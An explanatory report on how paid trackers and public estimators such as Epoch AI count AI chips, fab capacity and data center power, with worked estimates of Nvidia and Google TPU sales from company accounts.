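# Paid data on chip factories, data centers and AI chip counts, and how close public estimates come

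## What does it mean to count the world's AI compute?

AI compute is the computing power available for training and running artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built to do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia sells the most, and its chips are called GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. No company or public authority publishes a full count of these chips with their locations and users, so outsiders estimate the numbers. The most detailed free estimate, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is that chip designers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025.

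Two groups estimate the world's AI compute. Paid trackers sell counts and forecasts to subscribers, and the most cited is SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Public estimators publish their numbers and methods for free, and Epoch AI, a research institute, does this in the most detail. The two groups are not independent, because Epoch AI relies heavily on the parts of the paid trackers' research that become public. It also warns that its own work is no substitute for proprietary research.

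Different users need different measures of AI compute. Investors want the number of chips sold, because sales become revenue. Companies that buy chips want to know how tight supply will be next year. Grid planners need to know how many megawatts data centers will need, where and when. Export-control officials ask how many chips reached a given country, and forecasters of AI progress ask how much computing power the leading developers can use. Economists now use the counts too. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted the growth of AI computing clusters from Epoch AI's data, and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

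### One chip, from wafer to user

Nvidia designs the Blackwell GPU, its main product of 2025, but TSMC manufactures it. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. In a TSMC factory, or fab, machines build up many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is typically 300 mm across, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. TSMC then cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. A wafer produces dozens of usable AI dies, depending on their size and on the yield, the percentage of dies without fatal defects. At this stage, an outsider can try to count wafers.

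A Blackwell GPU needs two of these dies, plus high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, and TSMC joins it to the dies in a packaging process called CoWoS. Analysts usually state packaging capacity in wafers per month and memory supply in dollars. Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes the wafer about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the chip, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

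Chips are easiest to count when they are sold, because sales show up in company accounts, but they don't start running until later. Nvidia often sells to a server assembler such as Dell or Supermicro rather than to the company that will run the chips. Older GPUs mostly go into servers that hold eight, and most Blackwells go into racks that hold 72. The equipment is then shipped to a data center, where it needs network links, cooling and power. Someone who studies the buildings can estimate the installed base (the chips in place at a given date) or the site's capacity in megawatts.

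Even an installed chip can be counted under two companies. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its Memphis data center, to its competitor Anthropic. Those chips belong under xAI in a list of owners and under Anthropic in a list of users.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of them says little. Epoch AI therefore converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in 2023 and 2024. The formula in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is

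H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed),

where peak speed means the most 8-bit operations the chip can perform in a second according to its specifications. An 8-bit operation handles numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse format that AI companies now use widely.

A simple chip count hides large differences in computing power. Google's TPU v5e reaches about a fifth of the H100's peak, so the 388,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google received in the last quarter of 2023 equal about 77,000 H100 equivalents (388,000 × 0.199), or H100e. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put TPU shipments from Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, at roughly 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twice as many chips as in the 2023 estimate, but 26 times as much computing power. Similarly, Nvidia's newest models, the GB200 and GB300, made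 up about one in six AI chips at the end of 2025, with 3.4 million in existence, but supplied roughly 40% of the computing power by Epoch AI's figures.

The unit measures only arithmetic performance, which is a serious weakness. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, but Epoch AI's conversion counts each as exactly one H100e, even though they are not equal for many uses. To produce text, a language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, and the processor is idle for part of the time if the memory is too small or too slow. A large model also runs across many chips at once, so the links between them matter too.

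This affects growth rates as well as comparisons between chips. According to *AI chips*, a listing of Epoch AI's research, the institute introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.) Using that index, Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Someone using H100e to measure how much AI the world can run would have missed a large part of that year's growth.

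SemiAnalysis' free benchmark, described in *About InferenceX*, measures how fast real hardware and software serve a model. Its results correct the speed per chip in an estimate of total compute, but the number of chips still has to come from another source.

The choice of 8-bit arithmetic matters less, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. The ratio between two chips therefore tends to stay about the same at 16 bits, the format the Federal Reserve's staff used.

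### Why correct counts disagree

Even with perfect information, estimators would reach different totals, mostly because chips start running some time after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and only 12 million if it takes two. The gap is wide because sales were growing fast, with a fifth of the computing power in the count sold in the last three months of the year. The evidence on installation times is thin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and by late 2025 it spoke of weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before a company like CoreWeave receives the chips, which would make the full delay between sale and use longer.

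A chip count based on wafers or packages includes unsold stock in warehouses, but one based on sales leaves it out. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at what it cost to make, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that the company held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who were waiting for export approval. Counted as one H100e each, those chips would add 3 or 4% to the world total. Delivered chips can also sit in buyers' warehouses if the grid cannot supply enough electricity.

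Retired chips matter less, at least for now. Epoch AI puts a chip's likely working life at three to six years and does not subtract chips that owners have switched off. In 2022, Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, its previous flagship. They are equivalent to about 220,000 H100e, or about 1% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, so scrapping every one would barely change the total. Retirements will matter more if growth slows.

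A count based on buildings can also be too high because a site can stand partly empty for a long time. xAI's two Memphis data centers together held around 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 accounted for about 300,000 of that, which leaves perhaps 250,000 for the newer site, Colossus 2. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* listed Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center, at 1.5 million H100e. Counting it at that size in December 2025 would have overstated its compute about sixfold.

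### Which megawatts?

A power figure in megawatts can refer to at least three quantities. The smallest is the rated draw of the chips alone, which is 700 watts for each H100. IT power is the capacity available to all the computing equipment, including the servers' ordinary processors and the network switches. Facility power adds cooling and other overheads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 120 megawatts of facility power.

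Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips. PUE explains only part of that doubling, because servers and network equipment add overhead too. Confusing chip power with facility power can double a chip count. Dividing one gigawatt of facility power by an H100's rated 700 watts gives 1.4 million chips, while dividing by the more realistic 1,400 watts gives about 700,000.

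Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by then would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting overheads. By the rule of thumb, installing all of them would take more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity.

### How much there is, and how fast it is growing

That January release gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's later figure for the end of 2025 is the 20 million mentioned above, about three times the stock a year earlier. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* happens to give a similar figure, roughly 20 million, but it counts physical chips shipped by the five largest designers by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of the computing power.

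The best current measure of growth is the computing power that companies sell each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that this measure has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in volume. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. An older Epoch AI figure, 3.3-fold a year, covers growth in the total stock since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023.

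Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales have kept to the 2.5-fold trend since then, extrapolating from rounded numbers puts the running total at roughly 40 million around the end of September 2026.

These quantities are easy to confuse. In July 2026 the *New York Times*, in an article excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, reported that data centers held about 20 million AI chips, citing Epoch AI, and that the number would double roughly every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. But the nine-month doubling time in Epoch AI's data is for computing power sold per quarter. The number of chips should grow more slowly, because each generation does more work per chip. The 20 million also matches Epoch AI's figure for chips shipped by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet running at that date, and many more had shipped by July.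 The *Times* did warn that the industry's secrecy makes all of this hard to measure.

### Wrong totals, wrong splits and missing sites

Some disagreements do come from mistakes. For instance, an estimator who assumes too high an average price per chip will calculate too few chips from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI states the uncertainty in its estimates as a 90% interval, a range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For most of its chip estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

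An estimator who counts some of Meta's Nvidia chips as Microsoft's can still get the world total right, but the comparison between the two companies will be wrong. The published ranges for the two companies can also overlap even when there is little doubt about which has more chips. Both ranges include uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in all, which moves the two estimates in the same direction.

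Lists of data centers have a different problem. They leave sites out, so their total can be far too low even if every entry is accurate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its own dataset held only 10–20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's newer list is more complete. In July 2026 it had more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 would not reliably give a world total, because the list includes sites still under construction and it is not clear whether the 12 million includes their unbuilt capacity.

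Each of these errors takes different evidence to detect. When Nvidia announces how many GPUs it has shipped, outsiders can check their totals, but not who received the chips. A power bill from one site can confirm the entry for that site, but it can't reveal sites nobody has found. How much an error matters depends on what the count is used for. Someone forecasting the world's computing power can tolerate a bad split between companies or countries, but an official who wants to know how many chips reached China needs the split by country to be accurate.

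## What do the paid trackers measure, and how?

A free total for the world's AI chips already exists, so the paid trackers mostly sell breakdowns by chip, quarter, buyer and building. SemiAnalysis has the widest range of products. Its *The AI buildout, quantified* lists fourteen for institutional customers, four of which count something on the path from the fab to the data center. SemiAnalysis calls them models, but subscribers get a large spreadsheet of estimates and forecasts, updated through the year.

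### SemiAnalysis' chip, site and fab data

SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers more than 85 chip products from 22 vendors. For each product, it gives quarterly shipments and average selling prices, with forecasts to 2030. It also gives shipments and the installed base for more than 60 buyers, including hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft and Google), startups, governments, and neoclouds (chip-rental companies like CoreWeave). SemiAnalysis converts the installed chips into theoretical peak speed, which is also the basis of H100e. It then calculates an effective speed from the share of that peak each chip reaches when training a model.

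The same spreadsheet covers each chip's supply chain. It lists the wafers used for each chip every quarter, the packaging wafers and yields at TSMC and four other companies, and the number of HBM stacks on each chip. It also breaks down HBM prices by supplier and by customer.

For buildings, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* gives current and forecast IT power from 2017 to 2032 at more than 6,000 facilities belonging to over 200 companies. It separates the capacity a hyperscaler builds from the capacity it leases, and lists the end customer for each megawatt. Tracking a rented site like Colossus 1 requires this information. For OpenAI and Anthropic, SemiAnalysis also splits each building's megawatts between training and inference.

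Two more products cover the factories. SemiAnalysis' *Foundry Industry Model* tracks more than 20 foundries, which are companies such as TSMC that make chips designed by other companies. It lists each foundry's capacity, shipments and prices by process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 3 nm). It also splits wafer starts (the wafers that enter production) by customer. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of this customer data. It estimates that Apple's spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, and that Apple's share of TSMC's revenue was 20%, down from a peak of 25%.

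So far, though, the foundry product has detailed customer models only for Apple, Intel and Huawei. SemiAnalysis plans to add Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. For now, its wafer data for AI chips is in the Accelerator & HBM Model, so anyone who wants to know how many wafers Nvidia orders has to buy that model instead.

SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Equipment Model* covers an earlier step in the supply chain, the machines inside the fabs. It uses each chipmaker's planned wafer capacity at each node to estimate how many times a machine must project a circuit pattern onto each wafer, then how many lithography machines the fabs need, and then how much other equipment they will buy. Its annual figures run to 2028. They show how much leading-edge capacity chipmakers are preparing, but not which customers will get it.

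### Counting every chip twice

SemiAnalysis says it counts every chip product from both ends of the supply chain. It estimates how many chips suppliers could make, given their wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory production plans, then separately tracks actual shipments and reconciles the two.

For example, suppose a chip needs two dies and eight HBM stacks. In one quarter, the foundry processes 10,000 wafers for it, each with 60 dies, of which 80% work. That yields 480,000 good dies, enough for 240,000 chips. The packaging company has booked capacity for 220,000 chips. Memory makers plan to deliver 1.6 million stacks, enough for 200,000 chips. Memory is the tightest constraint, so the vendor can ship at most 200,000 chips from that quarter's supply.

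If the separate count of shipments comes to 180,000, the missing 20,000 chips could be sitting in a warehouse or waiting for a server assembler that is short of another part. SemiAnalysis says that supply constraints first show up in this gap. But the gap could also come from an error in either count. If the real yield is 72% rather than 80%, for example, there are only enough dies for 216,000 chips. That doesn't change the estimate here, because memory is still the tightest constraint, but it would in a quarter when dies were scarce.

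The check is more reliable the more independent the two counts are. If an analyst adjusts the shipment count until it fits the wafer count, their agreement is not evidence that either is right. SemiAnalysis describes its shipment figures as independent of what capacity implies, but the same product description says it builds them up from equipment requirements, wafer starts and packaging orders. It does not explain where the independent count comes from. It may come from the company's tracking of server racks, which it breaks down by assembler, such as Quanta, and by customer, such as Meta.

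As a further check, SemiAnalysis converts each operator's chip shipments into the power the chips will draw and compares this with the capacity of the operator's sites. If a company seems to have bought more chips than it can power, then some of the chips are in storage or in someone else's building, or one of the estimates is wrong. This check is an advantage of tracking both chips and sites, but combining them also means that an error in shipments can spread into the site data.

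### What the other sellers count

Several older market research firms sell data on chips and memory. TrendForce is known for memory and AI servers, and Omdia and IDC for servers and the chips inside them. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Wafer Demand by Top 2 Foundries, Q4 2025* (2026) covers TSMC and Samsung at nodes of 10 nm and below. It divides the wafers by application, so a subscriber can see how much advanced capacity goes to AI GPUs rather than phones or PCs, but this split does not show how much of the AI share belongs to Nvidia.

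The standard reference for fabs is the *World Fab Forecast* from SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers. It lists each fab's spending, capacity, technology and products, and forecasts six quarters ahead. A brochure from SEMI (2023) advertises detail on individual production lines, from planning to closure. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) estimates what TSMC charges for a wafer at 5, 3 and 2 nm, using a cost model, a database of fabs, technical analysis and TSMC's filings. Estimating the number of wafers from revenue requires a price like this.

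The site trackers mostly count megawatts, and several of them grew out of the property business. datacenterHawk says it follows more than 80,000 megawatts in 72 markets. It also sells over 2,200 "comps", records of comparable transactions that help a buyer judge a price. DC Byte covers more than 8,000 facilities and 400,000 megawatts, according to Neudata's *DC Byte*, an entry in a catalogue of data sellers. That capacity is about 20 times what all the AI chips sold by early 2026 would need, so most of it must be ordinary data centers or unbuilt sites.

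Aterio, which covers the United States, estimates many buildings' power statistically. Aterio's *About our Data Centers Dataset* shows the arithmetic for Meta's site in Prineville, Oregon, which used 1,243,306 megawatt-hours in a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 142 megawatts. If the site ran at 70 to 90% of its capacity, the capacity was roughly 160 to 200 megawatts. Most buildings have no published figure for electricity use, so Aterio fits a model to the size, location and other features of over 1,000 buildings and uses it to predict the power of the rest, with an 80% interval around each prediction.

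Aterio reports that its model accounts for 97% of the variation in power between buildings, but it does not say whether it measured this on buildings it had not used to fit the model. The outliers tended to be the newest buildings and those still under construction or only announced, where the usual relation between floor area and power does not hold. Many AI data centers are in that group, so the model could have large errors for them even if it fits well across all buildings.

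Sellers advertise how many facilities they list, but these counts are hard to compare. DC Hub, a low-cost service, claims more than 21,000 facilities, over three times as many as SemiAnalysis. One seller may count a campus as one facility while another counts it as ten buildings, and a long list may include many small sites with no AI chips. Epoch AI's free list has only about 60 sites, but they hold about a quarter of deployed AI compute.

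### Prices and licenses

SemiAnalysis does not publish prices for its institutional products. A customer describes what it wants to decide, and the sales team replies with a scope and a quote. SemiAnalysis sells its newsletter separately, and a subscription does not include access to any of the models.

Some smaller sellers do publish their terms. Cleanview's *Simple, transparent pricing* offers a building-by-building list of US data centers, with capacity, status, developer and tenant, for $9,000 a year for five users. A single download costs $4,900, and automated access adds $5,000 a year to a subscription. SEMI has charged $11,100 for a single-user license to its fab database, or $7,550 for members. At the low end, DC Hub's *Simple, Transparent Pricing* offers full access to its facility list for $9 a month.

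The only published prices for the bigger firms come from competitors that are trying to undercut them and so have a reason to quote high numbers. Cleanview puts annual contracts with S&P Global, Wood Mackenzie and New Project Media at $40,000 to $80,000. DC Hub gives $5,000 to $25,000 a year for a group that includes datacenterHawk, 451 Research and Synergy. Neither gives a price for SemiAnalysis.

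A license can restrict a researcher as much as the price does. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body that compiles chip sales, forbids anyone to reproduce its publications, even in part, without written permission. A researcher who buys data under such terms may be unable to show readers the numbers behind a conclusion. TeleGeography, which sells data center research, allows unlimited users within a subscribing organization. Researchers may also get access through a university. Princeton, for example, lists a 451 Research database among its data holdings that covers the ownership, capacity and utilization of individual data centers from 2014 to early 2026.

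### Paying for labor

A subscription can buy the labor of collecting and reading records that anyone could obtain, as well as access to facts that only insiders know. People who work from free sources can do that labor themselves, but no amount of effort will get them the insider facts.

For data center sites, buyers seem to be paying mostly for labor. SemiAnalysis says it tracks facilities with publicly available evidence, namely property records, permits, power data, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. County records show a land purchase before construction starts. Satellite images then show the ground being cleared, and later the generators and cooling equipment, which indicate how much power the designers planned for. Utility filings show when the electricity arrives. Epoch AI uses much the same material, and the *Methodology* for its data center list names news reports,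 satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

A campus in New Mexico shows how much work this can take. In June 2026, Oracle told investors the site would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article, put the date at 2029. They had found letters in which the state's environment department objected to the emissions limits for the planned gas turbines. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but the site still needed a gas pipeline, which the state land office had refused to let cross state land. The federal energy regulator then opened a full review of alternative routes. These records were all public but spread across several agencies, and the applicant for the turbine permits was Acoma, LLC, not Oracle.

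Satellite images also cost money, roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer at commercial prices, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, photographing one square kilometer at each of 6,000 sites twice a month would cost about $2.2 million a year. A bulk buyer would probably pay less, but the cost would still be beyond most research groups.

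Outsiders with less money can do part of the work. Journalists at Business Insider collected permits for diesel generators from every US state and traced the applicants to their parent companies. They found 1,240 data center sites, according to *American Data Centers* (2025), a blog post that analyzes the data. Other free lists contain much less information. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas* takes its locations and floor areas from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain.

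AI is making this labor cheaper. In an interview reposted as Versolexis' *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that several of his staff had worked on energy data for a year without breaking into that market. Then one employee used an AI coding tool to map US power plants and major transmission lines from public sources in three weeks. The tool cost about $6,000 a day, so the map cost at most about $126,000 in AI fees.

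However, SemiAnalysis is scornful when others do something similar. Knuhtsen and colleagues complain about "vibe-coded" data center forecasts, in which an AI tool collects press releases and accepts every announced gigawatt and opening date. These positions are compatible, because a tool that collects records of which power plants exist can be mostly right. Forecasting which announced data centers will open on time takes judgment about developers, permits and equipment, and that judgment may stay expensive for longer.

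Even for sites, public records may not explain everything in the product. A generator permit can help show a building's size, but not that Anthropic rents half the chips inside or uses them for training. Contract announcements and company filings reveal some of this. An older description of SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* described its public information as "including but not limited to" the usual records, without naming the other public sources. The argument that the product comes from labor on public records is strongest for a site's size and construction dates, and weaker for its tenants.

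### Paying for access

Tracking fab orders takes different methods and a lot of labor, though some of the inputs are again public. SemiAnalysis estimates a fab's capacity from the number of wafers its machines can process, then checks the result against company filings, customs data and the accounts of the foundry's customers. One of its tools predicts TSMC's spending from about 20 years of board approvals filed in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis says its trade dashboard gathers customs records from more than 40 exporting countries and has over 46 million data points.

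But SemiAnalysis also lists "primary research" among its foundry sources, and Patel has described what this can involve. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said that he attended more than 40 conferences a year while building the firm. He could not learn from research papers what factories were currently doing, so he asked people. He learned which companies supplied which others when this wasn't public, what a chemical cost, and how much of it a machine used. An older SemiAnalysis article promised details of TSMC's wafer supply agreements with customers such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, including prepayment terms, which an outsider cannot reliably get from a permit office.

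Some figures for a customer can be estimated without an insider. For Apple, SemiAnalysis starts with the number of devices shipped, works out which chips each device contains, and converts these into wafers. Someone with good phone sales data could try the same calculation. Packaging bookings and memory production plans are harder to estimate from outside because they concern chips that do not exist yet. Shipments to buyers are easier than those but harder than the Apple figures, since company accounts reveal some of them. SemiAnalysis does not say in its product descriptions which numbers came from a contact and which from a calculation, though subscribers to some of the models can ask its analysts.

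So the site result only partly applies to fabs and shipments. An estimator can work out total capacity and some customers' orders from public records and arithmetic, but probably needs contacts to learn the quarterly split of AI chip wafers, packaging and memory.

Other sellers also buy or trade for access. TeleGeography gets its prices anonymously from both buyers and sellers, so it can check one side against the other. datacenterHawk's transaction records probably come from similar access, since private lease terms are often confidential.

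Trackers depend on the companies that give them access. Patel told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it planned to present at a conference. Several companies that SemiAnalysis tracks, including Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave, have also contributed computing power to its free benchmark, and Patel told Sequoia Capital that the donated hardware was worth over $50 million. These ties do not show that the estimates are biased, and Patel points out that he published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips days after Nvidia's chief executive praised SemiAnalysis on stage. But a contact at a supplier may have reasons to exaggerate demand, and a reader who does not know the source cannot adjust for that.

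### What subscribers get, and how far to trust it

No free source offers quarterly shipments of 85 chip products to 60 named buyers, together with the wafer, packaging and memory orders behind them. No free list names the end users of thousands of data centers. Some of this data becomes public. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip production quotes quarterly totals for TSMC's 3 nm wafers from SemiAnalysis. But subscribers get the whole table and can see how it changes.

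Sellers' descriptions of their products don't show that the data is accurate, however detailed it is. Even the basic numbers in these descriptions change. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis said its *Datacenter Industry Model* covered more than 100 neoclouds "tracked site by site". Its newer description gives more than 20, although the number of facilities has risen from 5,000 to 6,000. The firm may have changed its definition or just its wording, but outsiders can't audit these marketing figures in either case.

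The trackers also contradict each other. Sightline Climate, another research firm, estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity expected in the United States in 2026 were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves, and that Sightline was probably tracking mainly large announced projects. That is plausible, but only subscribers can see the SemiAnalysis site list that would settle the matter.

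As evidence for their forecasts, Knuhtsen and colleagues say that their estimate of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, but this doesn't show that the estimate was accurate. They also count as a success their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, because it matched the company's own guidance. They wrote this in June of that year, too early to check the prediction against CoreWeave's actual year-end power.

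## How can chip sales be worked out from company accounts?

Companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish their revenue every quarter. An outsider who also knows roughly what a company charges for a chip can divide one by the other to get the number sold. For a single model, such as Nvidia's H100, the calculation is

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ its average selling price.

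Suppose a company earns $10 billion from AI chips in a quarter, and 60% of it comes from one chip that sells for $30,000 on average. Dividing that $6 billion by the average price gives 200,000 chips sold. Epoch AI uses this method for Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and AMD's chips. Nvidia publishes the most useful figures of the three companies, so Epoch AI's model of its sales is the simplest.

### Nvidia

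Revenue is an easy input to find because Nvidia reports its data center revenue each quarter, split into compute, which includes the GPUs, and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI uses only the compute part, which came to $38.9 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next year, and $111.0 billion in the first nine months of the year after. The compute figures include some software and cloud rental, but these brought in only about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware.

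The next input is the product mix. Nvidia does not regularly publish sales by model, but its executives give many details on earnings calls. For the quarter ending January 2025 they reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, and in the following quarter they put Blackwell at nearly 70% of compute revenue. Epoch AI uses judgment for the rest. It counts the H200 with the H100, and it sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, to zero because it has so little information about them. The executives' comments can mislead. In spring 2025 they described the switch to Blackwell as "nearly complete", but sales of the older H100 and H200 rose in the next quarter.

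Price is the least certain input. Big customers negotiate discounts, and press reports often don't specify whether a price covers a bare GPU or a GPU with its share of a server. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts estimated the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, the *Financial Times* cited a SemiAnalysis figure of $20,000 to $23,000. According to one cost breakdown, a complete server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the GPUs alone. But Nvidia sells most of its GPUs to server assemblers like Dell, so it receives only part of that premium.

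The price in the formula is Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU shipped, which is usually between the price of a bare GPU and a full server's price per GPU. For the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), Epoch AI assumes $27,000–35,000 in 2023, $25,000–32,000 in 2024 and $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

Blackwell's price per GPU is harder to estimate, because Nvidia's customers mostly install the chips in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis puts a rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Nvidia counts some of this money as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that supply parts. After allowing for both, Epoch AI estimates $35,000–40,000 per GPU for the GB200, the first main version. It then widens the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

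Epoch AI also estimated the price by adding up the cost of a B200's parts. This gave a production cost of about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000–32,000 if Nvidia's gross margin is 75–80%. That is entirely below the range Epoch AI uses. Nvidia's own CPUs explain part of the gap, since they are also in the racks and count as compute revenue. Epoch AI trusts the cost method less here because Nvidia publishes a margin for the whole company but not for the B200. If the lower price is closer to the truth, Nvidia has sold more Blackwells than the model estimates.

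The last step is to convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters into calendar quarters. Dividing the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by about $37,000 per GPU gives roughly 297,000 GPUs for November 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that sales are steady within a quarter, which puts two thirds of those GPUs, or 198,000, in 2024. Its table lists 201,000 for the fourth quarter of 2024. Blackwell sales were rising fast, so some of the GPUs counted in 2024 were probably sold in January.

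### The Hopper example

Epoch AI estimates that Hopper GPUs brought in about $126 billion outside China by October 2025. That is 4.2 million GPUs at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The difference between those prices is well within the spread of published reports, but it changes the count by more than the number of GPUs Nvidia sold in Hopper's best quarter.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a total of 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's revenue estimate is $26 billion higher, so dividing it by Huang's price overcounts the chips by about a million. Both of Huang's numbers look heavily rounded, which may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's total may also include server parts, software, or other chips such as the L40, though a forecast for 2023 put L40 sales at only $2–3 billion. If the extra revenue came from servers, dividing it by the price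 of a bare GPU counts server parts as GPUs. A price of about $30,000 avoids this because it includes those parts too.

However, Epoch AI based its price range on Nvidia's disclosed Hopper count as well as on market reports. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 it found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. That was reasonable, because a number from the chief executive is better evidence than a press report about prices. But the model's close match on Hopper is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would do without a disclosed number.

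### Google's TPU

Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centers, so its accounts contain no TPU sales to divide by a price. Epoch AI instead estimates the number of TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a physical chip, orders it from TSMC and sells it to Google. This takes several more steps than the estimate for Nvidia.

Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that 65–70% of this came from custom chips, which they call XPUs, and the rest from networking. Custom chips therefore brought in $8–8.5 billion, mainly from Google and Meta. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom, a figure that is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

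For 2025, Epoch AI had to guess more. Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion, which implies $13 billion for custom chips. Analysts attributed around 90% of that, or about $12 billion, to Google. As a check, Epoch AI scaled up the 2024 figure by about 75%, the growth in Google's capital spending, and got $12–13 billion.

Next comes the price. There are few reports of what Google pays, so Epoch AI builds the price from a bill of materials, an estimate of production cost added up from the chip's parts. The cost of the processor die depends on the price of a wafer and how many good dies it yields. The cost of the HBM is the number of gigabytes times the price per gigabyte, generally $10–20. TSMC's packaging adds more, as do power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing. The price then follows from

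price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

For the TPU v7, also called Ironwood, Epoch AI puts the production cost at $4,600–5,500 and Broadcom's margin at 50–65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Uncertainty about the margin therefore affects the price estimate more than uncertainty about the production cost, and the evidence for the margin is mostly indirect. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45–50% and said that margins in the AI business would be fairly consistent with those on Broadcom's other chips, which suggests a margin above 60%.

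Epoch AI's median price for the v7 is $12,000. The Information reported the same figure and another analyst estimated $13,000, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. At $8,000, the same revenue would mean 50% more chips than at $12,000.

The product mix is another weak point, because neither Google nor Broadcom publishes it. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts, who told it that production switches quickly from one TPU to the next. In January 2026 it revised the model to make these switches faster, and also lowered its margin estimates. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

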